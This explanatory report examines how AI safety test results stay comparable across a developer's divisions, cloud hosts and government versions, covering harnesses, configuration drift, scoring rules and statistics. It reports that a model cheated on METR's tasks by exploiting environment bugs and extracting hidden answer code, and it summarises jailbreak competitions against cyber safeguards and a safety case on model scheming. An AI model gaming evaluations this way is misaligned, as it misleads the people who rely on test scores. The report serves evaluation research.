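# Consistency of safety evaluation across an AI developer's divisions, subsidiaries and partners

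## The organisations involved and what it means for their results to be comparable

Safety evaluation means testing an AI model for the harm it could do or help people do. The organisation that trained the model, its developer, normally runs the first tests, but other organisations usually offer the model to users too. Companies in the same group build products on it, cloud companies sell access to it, and some large customers order their own versions. Each of these organisations may test the model again, judge the results by its own rules and report them in its own way. Their evaluations are consistent when a reader can compare the results to learn about the model and the products, without first having to account for differences in testing.

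The US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026. Most work on the problem compares rival developers' models, and far less compares the same model as offered by different organisations.

### One model, four routes to the user

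Suppose a developer trains a language model called Wren, which reaches users through four channels. The developer runs a chat app. A subsidiary sells a homework helper for children aged nine to thirteen. An independent cloud company runs Wren on its own servers and sells access to businesses, one of which has built a coding tool on it. A defence ministry uses a closed network to run a version that the developer trained further to work with classified documents.

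The subsidiary is an affiliate of the developer, which roughly means that one controls the other or both have the same owner, though statutes define the term differently. The cloud company is a host and normally not an affiliate. Real arrangements are similar. For government buyers alone, Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists access to its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, a government edition of its own app, and separate Claude Gov models for classified work.

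A checkpoint is one fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The configuration is everything else in the deployed system that shapes the model's behaviour: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), filters, tools such as web search, sampling settings, numerical precision, and the routing rules that send some requests to a different model. The chat app, the homework helper and the host all run the same checkpoint in different configurations, while the ministry uses a different checkpoint and a different configuration. A configuration can also change after testing while the checkpoint stays the same, a problem known as configuration drift.

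In the example, the organisations can see and change the following. Real contracts divide these powers in other ways.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the training records and the chat app's traffic; little of what happens at the host or the ministry | The checkpoint, and everything in the chat app |
| Subsidiary | Its own users' conversations, and whatever test results the parent shares | The homework helper's system prompt, filters and tools |
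| Host | Its servers and the copy of the weights on them; customers' traffic if the contract allows | Numerical precision, the length of text the model accepts, which filters are on by default |
| Host's customer | The answers that come back, and its own users' behaviour | The coding tool's system prompt and tools |
| Ministry | All use on its own network | Who gets an account, which tools and documents the model can reach |

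No organisation in the table has complete information, so any overall assessment of Wren's safety depends on them sharing results. Even the developer, which knows the model best, knows least about two of its four channels.

### What the model can do and what a user can get out of it

A capability test measures what a model can do. The tester runs the model through a harness, the software that gives it tasks, tools and limits and records its answers. The tester also uses elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by rewording prompts or allowing more reasoning time. Refusals interfere with such a test because they hide the ability the tester wants to measure.

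A safeguard test studies refusals directly. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring. The tester acts as a determined user and tries to get past them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats this work as an accompaniment to capability testing. It distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone who already has access from obtaining harmful behaviour; access safeguards, which keep that person out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures effective over time.

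Comparing the results of a capability test with those of a safeguard test is misleading. Suppose Wren, with its safeguards disabled, correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about handling a dangerous virus, while testers who attack the finished chat app, with all safeguards on, get useful help with 4 of 100 harmful requests. If the host publishes the 70 and the developer publishes the 4, the host's service looks many times more dangerous, though both services may use the same weights and filters. If safeguards are left on during a capability test, a low score might mean that Wren could not answer the questions, or only that its safeguards stopped it from answering.

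In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. The guidance does not cover testing the safeguards themselves, which the network treats as a separate activity. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.

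The distinction also largely determines which results apply to other products. A capability result depends mainly on the checkpoint, so the developer's virus score gives the subsidiary and the host some evidence about their own products. That evidence is imperfect because new tools can add abilities and further training can change them, and the International Network warns that different hosts may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. A safeguard result depends on the configuration and hardly applies to other products at all, so the 4 per cent from the chat app is no evidence about a homework helper with a different system prompt and filters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) makes the related argument that evaluators should test the interfaces people use as well as the programming interface, because whether safety mechanisms hold depends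 on the deployed system.

### Same standard, comparable methods, comparable reporting

A company that claims to evaluate safety consistently across its channels could mean any of three things, and each can be false even if the other two are true.

Comparability could mean that every channel applies the same standard, with the same list of risks and the same thresholds for action. Developers set these out in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a threshold is reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples. Suppose the developer and the host send Wren the same 500 harmful requests, grade the answers identically and publish everything, and both find that Wren gives useful help 6 per cent of the time. The developer holds the release back because its limit is 2 per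 cent, but the host starts selling Wren because its limit is 10 per cent. "Passed" therefore means different things in the two channels, even though the measurements agree.

A score means very little without an agreed threshold. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build safety benchmarks, one of whom complained that a good or bad score has no clear consequence beyond allowing a company to declare its product okay.

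Organisations that agree on risks and thresholds may still use methods that are not comparable. Suppose the developer and the ministry agree to worry about cyberattacks and to act if the model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. The ministry's contractor allows one try per task. The developer allows ten and counts a task as solved if any try succeeds. If Wren has a 12 per cent chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 per cent. The contractor would report 12 per cent and the developer 72 per cent, on opposite sides of the agreed threshold, even though the two versions they tested may be equally able. Full disclosure would let a reader notice the mismatch but not correct it, since real tries are not independent and the model cannot solve some tasks however many tries it gets.

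Such mismatches are common between companies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, found organisations using different test protocols, assumptions about the attacker, numbers of attempts and judges.

Reporting can fail even when the earlier steps went well. The subsidiary might use the developer's harness and thresholds, then publish only a single sentence saying that the homework helper met all safety requirements. The developer, by contrast, publishes a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its safety tests and their results. A parent or a school cannot tell from these that the two companies did the same work.

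*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, under which a report should state which safeguards were active, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and what result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against that list and found that many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) notes that results often arrive without the context needed to judge whether they are comparable, which leaves the interpretation to readers, who are least well placed to do it. This evidence concerns public reporting in general, and reports from one corporate group could be better, since a parent company can give every channel the same template.

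Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* states that these models went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other Claude models, and also that they refuse less when working with classified information. These statements can both be true, but the same testing could mean the same list of risks, the same procedures or the same pass marks. The announcement gives no test names or scores, so an outsider cannot tell which is meant. It is the company's own claim and does not support a comparison between the government models and the public ones.

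### When the tests ought to differ

Channels need not all run identical tests for their results to be comparable. Accountants faced this problem long ago. A staff paper from the IFRS Foundation, the organisation behind international accounting standards, quotes the profession's conceptual framework: "Comparability is not uniformity." According to the framework, making unlike things look alike helps a reader no more than making like things look different.

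The homework helper and the coding tool carry different risks. A ten-year-old using the homework helper may encounter sexual content or grow attached to the chatbot, while a programmer may lose a week's work if the coding tool deletes the wrong files. Running the file-deletion test on a homework helper that cannot access files would be uninformative, because it would always get a perfect score. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for testing AI systems, also starts from the observation that requirements and evaluation methods vary considerably between applications, and has each organisation assemble an assessment to suit its own objectives.

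This excuse seems strong for harms that fall on the user and weak for harms that the user intends. Children's needs differ from programmers', but an adult who wants help with a virus can download a homework app as easily as a chat app, and will use whichever complies first. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to compliance with its AI Act, requires elicitation to match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected context of use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Wren's context of use changes from channel to channel, but misusers can choose any public channel. The subsidiary therefore has good reason to add tests for emotional dependence, but not to drop the biology tests.

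The ministry's version is harder to compare because it refuses less than the chat app by design, so a comparison of refusal rates makes it look worse. It relies mostly on access safeguards, which let only vetted staff log in. Whether these make up for the missing refusals depends on what the safeguards are required to do. The ministry's version may well meet a requirement that no outsider can get help with a weapon, but vetting alone looks weak if the requirement also covers disloyal employees. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state the requirement first, preferably with the threat actors and assumptions behind it, and then list safeguards and collect evidence that they work. If developers did this for each channel, others could check whether each version meets its requirement instead of only comparing refusal rates.

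A company may be able to find a reason for any gap once it has seen the results. The best protection is probably for the organisation to record before testing how its evaluation will differ, why, and what will replace any test it leaves out. An unexplained difference should count as an inconsistency even if a good explanation might exist.

### Who relies on the comparison

A company's release committee decides whether to release a model. Signatories of the EU code commit to basing "go/no-go" decisions on whether they consider the systemic risks acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). A committee that approves Wren for the cloud based on the chat app's safeguard tests relies on filters that the cloud host may not have turned on.

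Customers have less information. NIST names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the people who use evaluation reports, and few of them could rerun the tests. A software firm that can buy Wren from either the developer or the host needs to know whether differences between their safety reports come from the services or only from the testers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add insurers and investors to those who need dependable information, and argue that shared independent assessments would spare companies and agencies from trying to evaluate these systems alone.

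Regulators face a mismatch between what they regulate and what people use. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the EU code that covers severe risks, applies to model providers but not to the AI systems that others build with their models. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An official who uses those powers on Wren will receive the developer's evidence about the model and have to work out how much of it applies to the homework helper.

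An audit can mislead even when its findings are true. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer keeps many versions at once, including some with different guardrails for particular customers or government agencies, and that an audit can correctly find the flagship product well controlled while missing a riskier version elsewhere. They would have auditors assess the company as a whole. In Wren's case, auditors would request the ministry's results as well as the chat app's, and ask which of the two sets of tests the ministry's version was expected to pass.

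## Which versions of a model the tests cover

Every test result comes from one version of a model in one setup, but people often use it to judge other versions and setups. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion that the tested part is too small to support. Three of the errors they describe are about what the tests cover.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for treating a well-controlled flagship model as representative of riskier versions elsewhere. Easily overlooked versions include preview builds for partners, internal research models, weights copied to a customer's own data centre, and in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product. At the higher of the four AI Assurance Levels they propose for audits, auditors would examine more of these versions in more detail.

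Configuration drift can begin when someone switches on a tool, relaxes a filter's threshold, or changes the routing rules for some users or times of day. Earlier test results apply to the old setup, and it is a mistake to assume they also apply to the new one. The same mistake occurs if auditors test a staging copy and nobody checks that it matches the product.

Non-compositional safety means that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm once other software gives it tools and lets it work for hours. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. A complete list of versions would fix portfolio blindness, and a log of changes would reveal drift, but testers can usually find an unsafe combination only by testing the assembled product.

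### One set of weights sold as two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations: Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5, for the public. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, separate detectors that step in when a conversation turns to subjects such as hacking or advanced biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers both products, and Anthropic chose which one to test depending on the question. Anthropic kept this arrangement for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as described in the *System Card* (2026) for those models.

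The findings about biological and chemical weapons apply to both products because they concern what the weights make possible. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It judges that the model falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones, though it says this is much less clear than for earlier models. Fable 5's classifiers limit the public's access to this ability, but they would not restrict a state that stole the weights, a possibility Anthropic discusses. The capability finding therefore matters even to someone concerned only with the public product.

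The automated tests on novel weapons used the final, released version of Mythos 5. The expert red-teaming, the trials of how much the model helps people, and the automated tests on known biological weapons used an earlier snapshot with its harmlessness safeguards removed. Anthropic did not directly compare that snapshot's performance with the final model's, but expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. That seems likely, though a small comparison would have been better evidence.

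Alignment results, which describe how the model tends to behave when it acts on its own or a user tries to misuse it, also carry over fairly well. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar, since the underlying model is the same. The system card makes a similar inference about resistance to malicious attacks while the model uses tools. However, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers catch, so Fable 5's users sometimes get answers from a different model. Public release also widened the ways in which a misaligned model could do damage, so Anthropic had to do more work on the risk assessment, considering whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

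Anthropic publishes cyber capability scores for Mythos 5 but no separate scores for Fable 5. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts (221 of 250) on a test built around the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. On another exploitation test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

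This is probably a fair description of what most users get, but a measurement would be more exact. The safeguards flagged an attempt after 27 turns on average, and Anthropic does not report how far the model had got by then. After a flag in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user sees a notice. The main programming interface (API) instead blocks the request by default, and no model answers unless the customer has arranged a fallback. Even the public product therefore has several configurations, and the comparison with Opus 4.8 fits some of them better than others.

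The tests of the cyber safeguards provide evidence about Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, because the relevant safeguards are lifted for Mythos 5's partners. Anthropic built an automated attacker that got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards. But much of the outside testing was on neither product. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break safeguards fitted to Opus 4.8 that were very similar to Fable 5's. They found two ways to complete single tasks but no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. The private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic notes that the two defences differ, because one component reads the model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model. The public competition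 therefore gives only indirect evidence about Fable 5, the product that the public uses.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested capability on early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and safeguards on the launch version of Fable 5's cyber defences. The Mythos 5 checkpoints completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 6 of 10 attempts, the same result as an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Testers got Fable 5 to answer single harmful questions within hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete long one.

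Pre-release testing with the safeguards off shows roughly what the public product could do if its safeguards failed, though an early checkpoint may be weaker or stronger than the one that shipped. It doesn't measure how often the safeguards fail. The institute's safeguard test provides some evidence on that, but the institute called the results interim and warned against using the time its testers needed as a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness.

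### What a system prompt is worth

Anthropic tested Fable 5 for everyday harms through the API with no system prompt, and again with a near-final version of the system prompt for its consumer app, claude.ai. On single harmful requests in seven languages, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09 per cent of the time through the API and Fable 5 96.94 per cent, a difference within the margins of error. Fable 5's extra classifiers probably made no visible difference because most of these requests fall outside the subjects they cover. With the claude.ai prompt, Fable 5's figure rose to 98.51 per cent, which cut its failures by about half, from 3.1 to 1.5 per cent.

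The effect was much larger in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 58 per cent (±14 points) of them through the API and 96 per cent (±6 points) on claude.ai. A product built on the API starts near the lower figure unless the business building it writes instructions comparable to the app's. Quoting the app's 96 per cent for that product would be portfolio blindness, even though both use the same weights.

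Anthropic describes these Fable 5 results as a snapshot of early June 2026, because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from models. Two days after publishing the system card, Anthropic revised it to describe a new version of the safeguard against using Fable 5 for frontier AI development. The new version passed flagged requests to an Opus model. In the same revision, Anthropic corrected the label "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections on capabilities. If a developer can attach results to the wrong configuration in its own system card, a customer comparing several companies' documents can easily do the same.

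### The same questions through two interfaces

Researchers outside the companies have measured how much test results depend on how a model is accessed. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compared GPT-5.3 Instant on ChatGPT's website and through OpenAI's API, with web search on and off in each. The researchers used 198 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. They asked each question three times in each of the four conditions, all within one week, and collected 4,812 responses. They stayed logged out of the website so that personal history couldn't affect the answers, and they kept each service's own settings because they wanted to audit the services as people use them.

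The share of correct answers, in per cent, was as follows.

| Questions and search setting | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5 | 85.9 |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6 | 84.4 |

With search off, the website scored slightly lower than the API on both benchmarks, though the difference was statistically significant only on SafetyBench. Search lowered every score, and the API's SafetyBench score fell by 7.9 points, which put it below the website's score with search. A company that tested the API without search and then sold a product with search would have reported the highest of these SafetyBench scores for a service that might get the lowest.

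Some of the variation is noise, since the model does not always give the same answer twice. With search on, the website gave inconsistent answers to 21 per cent of the BBQ questions over three tries. To separate noise from the effect of the interface, the researchers compared pairs of answers to the same question. On BBQ with search off, two API answers disagreed 8.9 per cent of the time, two website answers 10.0 per cent, and one answer from each 13.0 per cent. The interface therefore accounts for some of the disagreement, but most of it would occur anyway. Sources differed far more than answers did. With search on, only 4 per cent of the web pages cited for a question were cited by both the API and the website.

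The study also makes a strong claim that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. The principle seems right, but the evidence is thin. The model declined to answer only six times, on four BBQ questions, and for three of those questions it refused in just one of three runs. In both benchmarks the model chooses among given answers, so the results show little about whether it would help someone do harm. The study also can't identify which layer of the website caused the differences, because it deliberately left the system prompts uncontrolled. It gives good reason to check a result from one interface on another, but it is weak evidence about which interface is safer.

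### Keeping evidence attached to a version

The weights eventually change too. Engineers in other industries handle this with configuration management, controlling and recording changes so that everyone knows which version a piece of evidence is about. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for it in a safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation.

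The reviewers objected that developers update models continually between major releases, and that evidence about one version doesn't guarantee anything about a later one. They cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to an already validated security product crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. DeepMind had limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues found this limit too informal because nothing measurable would show that the case had expired. They want developers to name the events that require a new evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats.

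A guarantee is a demanding standard. Without meeting it, tests of version X are still useful evidence about a changed version, X + δ, when the change is small and someone knows what it was. Even if it guaranteed nothing, a record of changes would help outsiders, who usually don't know what changed.

The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and guardrails. Their own description of a realistic internal deployment had eleven components, of which DeepMind's evaluations tested only one, the language model. They argue that memory and documents supplied during use could give the whole system an awareness of its situation that the model lacks in a single test session. This would be another example of non-compositional safety, though the reviewers did not demonstrate it on a working system. They also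 could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve a deployment or had published it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard of a deployment decision.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in 2025 raised the more basic question of whether a new version needs its own report at all. OpenAI published no report for it, although it had published them for earlier fine-tuned models. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a company spokesperson responded by pointing to its Preparedness Framework, which focuses on severe harms and on deployments that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritise testing models more powerful than the industry's current frontier.

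OpenAI was in effect saying that its existing evidence covered the new model. That is a reasonable argument about severe harms if GPT-4.1 was no more capable than models the company had already assessed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but that OpenAI should be clearer about having dropped an earlier commitment. Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI, objected that OpenAI was marketing GPT-4.1 as a successor to its most popular model for businesses, so many companies would simply switch to it.

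SplxAI tested that switch on a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules, which it had written for the older GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow misuse. A new system prompt that followed OpenAI's guidance did better, but took four to five hours to get right. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, and its first comparison favoured the model for which it had written the rules. Still, instructions that work on one checkpoint may work much less well on the next. Many customers would have made the same switch, and a test for severe capabilities would not have caught the problem.

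### A coverage table for Wren

A developer can keep track of all this with a table that shows which test results still apply to each channel. Suppose Wren's developer has run five tests. Two measure capability with safeguards off, one through questions about dangerous viruses and the other through hacking tasks with tools. The third measures how often the bare model, with no system prompt or filters, refuses requests. In the fourth, the developer attacks the finished chat app's safeguards, and in the fifth, it checks how the app treats vulnerable users.

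In the table, "carries over" means that the result depends on the weights, the channel uses the same weights, and nothing added in that channel is likely to change the result. "Short" means repeating a sample of the test, perhaps 50 items out of 500, and running the rest if the sample's results look different from the original ones. "Full" means rerunning the whole test. No standard prescribes these marks, and a cautious auditor might make several of them stricter.

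| Channel | Virus questions | Hacking with tools | Bare model's refusals | Attack on safeguards | Vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Homework helper | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over | Full | Full |
| Coding tool on the host's cloud | Short | Full | Short | Full | Short |
| Ministry's version | Full | Full | Full | Full | Short |

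The homework helper uses the developer's checkpoint and adds no powerful tools, so the first three results carry over. The last two do not, because its filters, system prompt and users are different. The coding tool should have the same weights, but the host may have changed how it runs them, which a short retest can check. The coding tool also needs a full hacking test because it gives the model tools that the developer never tried. Few programmers will discuss self-harm with it, but at least a short test is worth doing because such a result can depend heavily on the system prompt, as Anthropic's figures show.

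No test results carry over to the ministry's version, because further training changed its weights and, by design, its refusals. Because its users are vetted adults at work, a short test of the last column may be enough.

Suppose every channel has been tested and passed. The developer then loosens a chat app filter that had been blocking students' ordinary questions about infection. The host's service uses the same filter, while the homework helper and the ministry have their own.

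| Channel | Virus questions | Hacking with tools | Bare model's refusals | Attack on safeguards | Vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Stands | Stands | Stands | Full for biology, short for the rest | Short |
| Homework helper | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Coding tool on the host's cloud | Stands | Stands | Stands | Full for biology, short for the rest | Short |
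| Ministry's version | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |

The results in the first three columns still hold because those tests ran without the filter. The attack on safeguards needs repeating in full for biology, and in part for other subjects, since requests that the old filter stopped by accident may now get through. The results in the last column also need revisiting, because someone in distress who asks about poisons might previously have triggered the filter but will now get an answer from Wren itself.

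If the developer had replaced the checkpoint instead of changing the filter, every entry for the chat app would have reopened, including tests of filters and instructions that nobody had changed. Changing the filter reopens only four of the twenty entries, but two of those are for the coding tool, which the developer does not run. Unless the developer tells the host about the change and the host tells its customer, the coding tool will stay on sale based on a test of the old filter.

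## How test procedures and results are made comparable

A short retest of a product is informative only if a change in score reflects a change in the product. If the host repeats one of the developer's tests on its own copy of Wren and gets a worse result, its service may be worse, but the host may also have run the test differently or got an unusual batch of answers by chance. Making results comparable mostly means ruling out method and chance as explanations for a difference in scores.

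### From the task set to the score

Both organisations need to use the same tasks in the same version and language, and sometimes at the same time, because the correct answers to some questions change. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a question about who is prime minister of Canada. Tasks also become less useful once they are public, because a later checkpoint may have been trained on them and score higher without being more capable.

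The harness controls how much of its earlier work the model can see, how long it can run and what happens after an error. If the developer's harness repeats a request that timed out while the host's harness counts it as a failure, the host will report a lower score for the same model. Tools can have larger effects. A model with web search may find a benchmark's answers online, and a model that can run code can calculate what it would otherwise have to guess. NIST suggests setting standard expectations for what an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task on its own) may use on each benchmark, partly because this makes cheating easier to catch.

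Elicitation is harder to standardise. The International Network separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators judge them. It wants the judging always to be the same, but accepts that a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of another's ability, so evaluators looking for each model's best performance may need different prompts. This exception matters less across one developer's channels. The developer and the host are testing the same checkpoint, so a prompt that works for one should work for the other, and they have little reason not to share it.

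Evaluators who improve their prompts by trial and error can also accidentally inflate a score. The International Network suggests setting aside two to five tasks for manual experiments, using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and keeping the rest for the reported result. If the host tunes its prompts on the same questions it reports, its copy of Wren will look more capable than the same weights do elsewhere.

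Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because providers process requests in batches, which can alter the calculation. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, and increasing it usually raises both the score and the cost. The host might also run the model at lower numerical precision, which a model equality test can help detect.

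Organisations that make the same number of attempts can still get different scores if they combine the results differently. Suppose Wren gives a harmful answer to each prompt in a set one time in five, and each organisation tries every prompt five times. On average, an organisation that counts every answer will report 20 per cent. One that takes the majority verdict for each prompt will report 6 per cent, and one that fails a prompt after any harmful answer will report 67 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is the chance that a single request gets a harmful answer, while the 67 per cent figure is closer to the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying.

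The grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether an answer was harmful. The scoring rule determines how each judgement counts. An answer that starts with a refusal and then gives half the instructions might count as safe, harmful or something in between, and the organisations need to agree on which before they see any answers.

### How far the method can move a score

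ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so a model has to work out the aim by playing. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations, so that it can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter.

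| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Switching harnesses changed the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so adding a fixed amount can't convert one harness's scores into the other's. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, so someone who tested only with the adapter might conclude that effort hardly matters.

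ARC Prize regards both results as valid answers to different questions. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with its own provider's features. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9 per cent from the Provider Adapter beside the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the gap was about 55 points, which is still large but far less than 92. OpenAI had already explained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), how much retained reasoning and compression had helped Sol.

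The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

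METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The three estimates differ only in how METR treated cheating, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

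Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers using the same scoring rule might still get different time horizons.

Both cases concern capability. They show that the test method can change a score enormously, but they do not measure its effect on how often a product gives harmful answers.

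### Whether a difference is larger than chance

Suppose the developer and the host have agreed on every step. Each sends 400 harmful requests to its own service. The developer finds 12 harmful answers, a rate of 3 per cent, and the host finds 26, a rate of 6.5 per cent. The difference is 3.5 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if they repeated the test, is

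SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of prompts. Here that is √[(0.03 × 0.97)/400 + (0.065 × 0.935)/400], or about 1.5 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 0.6 to 6.4 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the true difference could be anything from trivial to serious.

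ISED recommends reporting an interval with almost every result. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89 per cent, and ISED warns that a rival's score of 87 might not be a real improvement because the intervals overlap. That is correct for those two scores, but calculating an interval for the difference is safer in general, because overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. The developer's interval of 1.3 to 4.7 per cent overlaps the host's interval of 4.1 to 8.9 per cent, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero.

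The formula assumes that all 800 answers are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. This is false if both organisations used the same 400 prompts, because a prompt that gets past one service's safeguards will often get past the other's. The standard error should then come from the prompts on which the results differ:

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Here b is the number of prompts on which only the developer found harm, c is the number on which only the host did, and n is the total number of prompts. If 8 prompts produced harmful answers for both the developer and the host, b is 4 and c is 18, and the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 5.8 points. Pairing the prompts gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of testing.

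Clustering usually widens the confidence interval. Suppose each organisation instead wrote its own 40 requests, each in ten versions. Ten versions of one request give less information than ten different requests, so the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the 400 prompts give as much information as about 108 independent ones. The interval now runs from −2.2 to 9.2 points, and the host can no longer conclude that its service is worse. A reader who sees only "12 of 400" and "26 of 400" cannot tell which interval is right.

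Repeated attempts at one prompt also form a cluster. NIST's *New Report* introduces NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistical models for such data. NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences between questions, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models estimated uncertainty more efficiently than existing non-regression methods, and also estimated each question's difficulty. Two company divisions with a few hundred prompts could start with the formulas above, but an organisation comparing many products and many attempts would probably need something like NIST's approach.

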